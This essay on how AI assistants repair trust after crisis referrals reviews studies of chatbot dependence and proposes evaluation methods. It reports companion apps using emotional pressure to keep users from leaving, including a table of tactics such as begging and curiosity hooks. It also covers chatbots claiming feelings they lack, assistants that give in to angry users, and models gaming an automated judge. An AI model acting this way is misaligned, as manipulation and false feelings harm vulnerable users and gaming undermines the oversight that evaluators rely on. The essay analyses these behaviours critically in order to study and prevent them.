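Separate averages can hide what happens in individual conversations. Suppose two assistants each face 100 users who object to a warranted crisis referral.

| | Good repair | Kept the intervention | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Assistant B | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Assistant A gave in to 20 users, who felt better, and repeated the script to another 20, who didn't. It has the same averages as Assistant B but handled 20 fewer conversations well. A test should therefore count a success only when the assistant repairs the rupture and keeps the intervention in the same conversation.

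The safety intervention should count as kept only if the crisis service is still available and the assistant has neither told the user to ignore it nor provided anything it had rightly refused. Changing a call to a text would still count, because the user can still reach a person. Clinicians could judge the repair from the conversation without knowing which model took part, and they shouldn't give credit just because the user ends up cheerful.

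The test also needs to include conversations where the intervention was a mistake. To pass these, the assistant must admit that it misread the situation and withdraw whatever it no longer has reason to keep. If half the conversations were of this kind, an assistant that always backed down would fail half the test, as would one that never did.

Clinicians would have to decide beforehand which interventions were warranted, and they won't always agree. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians' ratings of suicide risk in the simulated conversations matched the intended level 72% of the time. Most of the other ratings were lower than intended. Some of the simulated users may not have conveyed the danger they were meant to be in, but this happens with real people too. Several clinicians should label each case, and the developer should report the disputed ones separately.

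An automated judge could handle more conversations, but in the same study the judges missed 15% to 23% of clinicians' ratings of "potentially very harmful". A developer who trained a model against such a judge could teach it the failures that the judge overlooks, so clinicians should keep checking a sample of conversations.

The objections should also come from users who range from mildly hurt to furious, some straight after the intervention and others dozens of messages later. The developer should publish the result for the worst-served group as well as the average. An assistant that has learned to give in to anger could still keep the crisis number for 99% of users while dropping it for most of the angriest ones.

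## Could repair do harm of its own?

An assistant could repair a rupture, keep the crisis number on the screen and still leave the user worse off. It might regain users' trust so well that they stop turning to other people. It might also pressure them emotionally to stay, as some companion apps do, or reassure them by claiming feelings it doesn't have and making promises it can't keep. Trials of ordinary chatbot use give some support to the worry about dependence, but none tested repair after a refusal or referral.

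### Does a supportive chatbot keep people from human help?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and told them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked.

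In a month-long study, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it than those who used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. On average, loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

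The randomised comparisons are better evidence. People told to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Both differences faded with heavier use.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same participants, is less reassuring. It compares whom they would choose to talk to about a personal issue before and after the month: an AI, a human, both or neither.

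| Topic of the daily chats | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because topics were assigned at random, the personal conversations probably caused much of the shift. However, these are stated preferences, and the researchers didn't track whom people actually turned to. Users were less likely to choose a human afterwards the more often ChatGPT expressed empathy, but also the more often it pointed them to sources of support. This suggests that people with more troubles received more of both kinds of message.

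Even one conversation can reduce the wish to talk to someone else. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 592 people discuss a personal problem with either a neutral AI or one that affirmed their views. Those who got the affirming AI felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through, and expected to have to work harder to make a friend, partner or relative understand. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the affirming AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but spent as much time with other people. A user who feels fully heard after a crisis referral might likewise see less reason to call anyone, although admitting that a reply was hurtful is different from affirming someone's opinions.

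People seem to grow more attached to a chatbot that behaves as if it wants a relationship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal processing to make it more or less relationship-seeking, which included expressing emotions and claiming to have had experiences. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the less relationship-seeking versions, the more relationship-seeking ones raised people's sadness when conversations ended and their intention to seek AI companionship, each by about 6 points out of 100. They had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or wellbeing. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a more relationship-seeking version, one extra person would come to want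 the AI more while liking it less.

Comparisons with other activities give less cause for concern. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days with either the companion app Replika or word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

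UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. A chatbot designed as an ideal friend expressed more empathy than the human partners and eased bad moods, but it reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

Harm may take more than a few weeks to appear. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, mostly because heavier users spent less time with people in person. But the researchers measured in-person time and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others first.

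These results suggest that a few minutes of conversation a day is unlikely to do most adults much harm within a month, but they provide little evidence about people in crisis. The best reply to the objection is that someone who closes the window feeling rejected doesn't necessarily go on to talk to a person. A repair may also take only a few messages, whereas the shifts in attachment came from weeks of daily conversation. Shi and colleagues suggest that an AI should encourage users to contact people whenever a conversation turns emotional, and a repair message can include that encouragement.

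### Repair and the tactics that stop people leaving

Some companion apps already try to win people back when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports 1,200 short chats on six apps, in which a language model played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges. On the five mainstream companion apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. Because the users were simulated, these figures show how the apps respond to a nearly new user, but not how often real users get such replies.

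The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the study, send a goodbye, and receive one of six replies at random.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
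| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 0.93 | 42 |

People kept writing after the hint because they were curious, and many of the extra messages after the other replies came from anger. They didn't stay for enjoyment. Of 250 people who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to go.

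In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. In a third, people recognised the hint as manipulative but were no more inclined to abandon the app or warn others about it than people who saw a plain goodbye. A developer who relied on complaints to find manipulative tactics would miss the most effective one.

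No independent replication seems to have appeared. De Freitas discussed the study on Tech Policy Press's podcast *When Users Say Goodbye to AI*, where another researcher, Michal Luria, described chatbots that create a sense of intimacy to prolong use.

Good repair can look uncomfortably similar to the hint. Suppose the invented user responds to the crisis number with "Forget it. Bye," and the assistant writes, "Before you go, are you safe tonight?" That reply comes at the same moment and could begin with the same words. Therapists also learn not to take "forget it, it's fine" at face value, and an assistant that copied them too closely would keep questioning people who want to leave.

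De Freitas and colleagues define the tactic as an appeal to a specific emotion, made after someone has clearly signalled that they are leaving and meant to override that decision by exploiting their vulnerability. This definition fits the begging chatbot but is hard to apply to borderline cases, because it requires judging what a message is meant to do. A more usable test is whether the repair makes it easier for the user to accept outside help or to leave.

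Asking whether the user is safe passes, because the user can go if the answer is yes, and the next step is the crisis line or an ambulance if it is no. "Stay here while you ring your sister" also passes, although it prolongs the conversation, because the user ends up talking to someone else. "I'd hate for us to end like this" fails because it gives the user only a reason to feel guilty. Asking a third time whether they are safe, after two clear answers, also fails unless something new suggests danger.

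A developer who adopts this test can't count a longer conversation as a better repair. Companies that earn more when users stay in the app longer have a reason to interpret the test in their own favor, so an outside auditor could repeat the farewell study with simulated users who leave just after a crisis referral.

### What can an assistant truthfully say?

Companion chatbots often claim to have feelings. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes one that told a user, "You mean so much to me, and it hurts to see you remain stuck". *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes another that mentioned "the love that we shared". Whether a language model feels anything is unsettled, so an assistant can't honestly present hurt or love as fact. Many repair statements don't need such claims, but some of those statements are true only under certain conditions.

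| Statement | When it is true | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| "I misread you." | The assistant wrote the mistaken reply, and the conversation shows the mistake | "You were telling me about your evening, and I answered as if you'd asked for medical advice." |
| "This limit is not about you." | The same rule applies to everyone, whatever they have written before | "You did nothing wrong by telling me." |
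| "I'm sorry that was so abrupt." | The reply was abrupt, though "sorry" may also suggest regret | "That was too abrupt." |
| "I was worried about you." | Nobody can confirm it | "What you wrote sounded dangerous." |
| "I'll always be here." | Never, because the company can end the chat or retire the model | "You can write here again tonight," if the product allows it |

Telling a user "This limit is not about you" is kind but often only half true. The rule may be general, but the user's words triggered it, and a product that carries safety notes between conversations may treat this user differently from a friend who types the same sentence. Most people probably want to know whether they are in trouble, and the assistant can answer that directly.

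Rereading the conversation can help a model check whether it misread the user. Its explanation of why it did so deserves less confidence, since a model can produce a plausible reason whether or not it is the real one. None of the studies described here tested whether a model explains its own refusals accurately.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with the warmer versions raised people's belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points out of 100. This is some evidence against answering the honesty objection by saying that people know they are talking to software and take "I was worried" as a figure of speech. However, claims of feeling were only one part of that warmth, so they may not have caused the change.

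Assistants may lose little by leaving such claims out. Participants rated the warmer and colder versions equally helpful. They found the warmer versions more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. An honest assistant still has to be friendly, though. Of the people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

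### Trust that matches reliability

Attempts to repair trust can restore too much of it. Researchers who study automation call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can and can't do, a definition that *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) credits to Lee and See. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) explains that too much trust leads people to misuse a system and too little leads them to stop using it. A user with calibrated trust might rely on an assistant to help word a message to a sister, but not to notice that the user has taken an overdose.

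Some loss of trust is correct after a mistaken intervention. Suppose a user believes that an assistant judges danger correctly 95 times in 100, when the true figure is 80. The assistant then misreads a harmless remark, and the user's estimate drops to 50. A good repair would raise the estimate to about 80. A moving apology that returned it to 95 would score better on most trust questionnaires but leave the user less safe.

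Researchers usually test whether trust is calibrated by making a system more or less trustworthy and measuring how much people rely on it, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026). A developer could test repair the same way, by having two assistants give the same apology, one that rarely misreads people and one that often does. If users then relied on both equally, the apology would be persuading them without helping them judge how reliable each assistant is.

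For someone in danger, trust in the assistant also matters less than willingness to seek help, and a person can have one without the other, as some patients in the Cleveland hospital survey did. A user who decides the assistant is useless but texts a crisis line has still done well. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more dependent on it, although the researchers measured both at the end and can't say which came first. Developers who follow up with users should therefore ask whether those users would tell someone next time, rather than how much they trust the assistant.

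### When there is nobody else

All this assumes that the user has somebody to turn to. For people who don't, attachment to the assistant may keep them in the conversation, where the assistant can still offer them a crisis line.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews with young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman had curled up on the floor crying, certain that no human could or would help her, and her AI companion comforted her until she felt at peace. Another participant saw a therapist twice a week and used a companion app to get through bad moments between sessions. Most participants thought the relationship had been good for them, though people who regretted theirs may have been less likely to take part. Elizabeth Dunn, whose research group ran the student trial, also thinks AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as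 some older adults.

An assistant that kept its distance on principle might have left that woman with no comfort, so this view is persuasive on the night of a crisis, but it is weaker over the following months. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be no one else. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to growing attachment, cites studies in which chatbots eased loneliness about as much as human contact did, and others that found harm. It concludes that encouraging near-total dependence is wrong whichever findings are right.

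The attachment is also fragile because a company controls the app. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play. A person whose only support is an app can lose it in an update, so an assistant that has regained someone's trust should use that trust to help them find a second source of support. That source needn't be a close friend or a therapist, since the students who became less lonely were texting a stranger.
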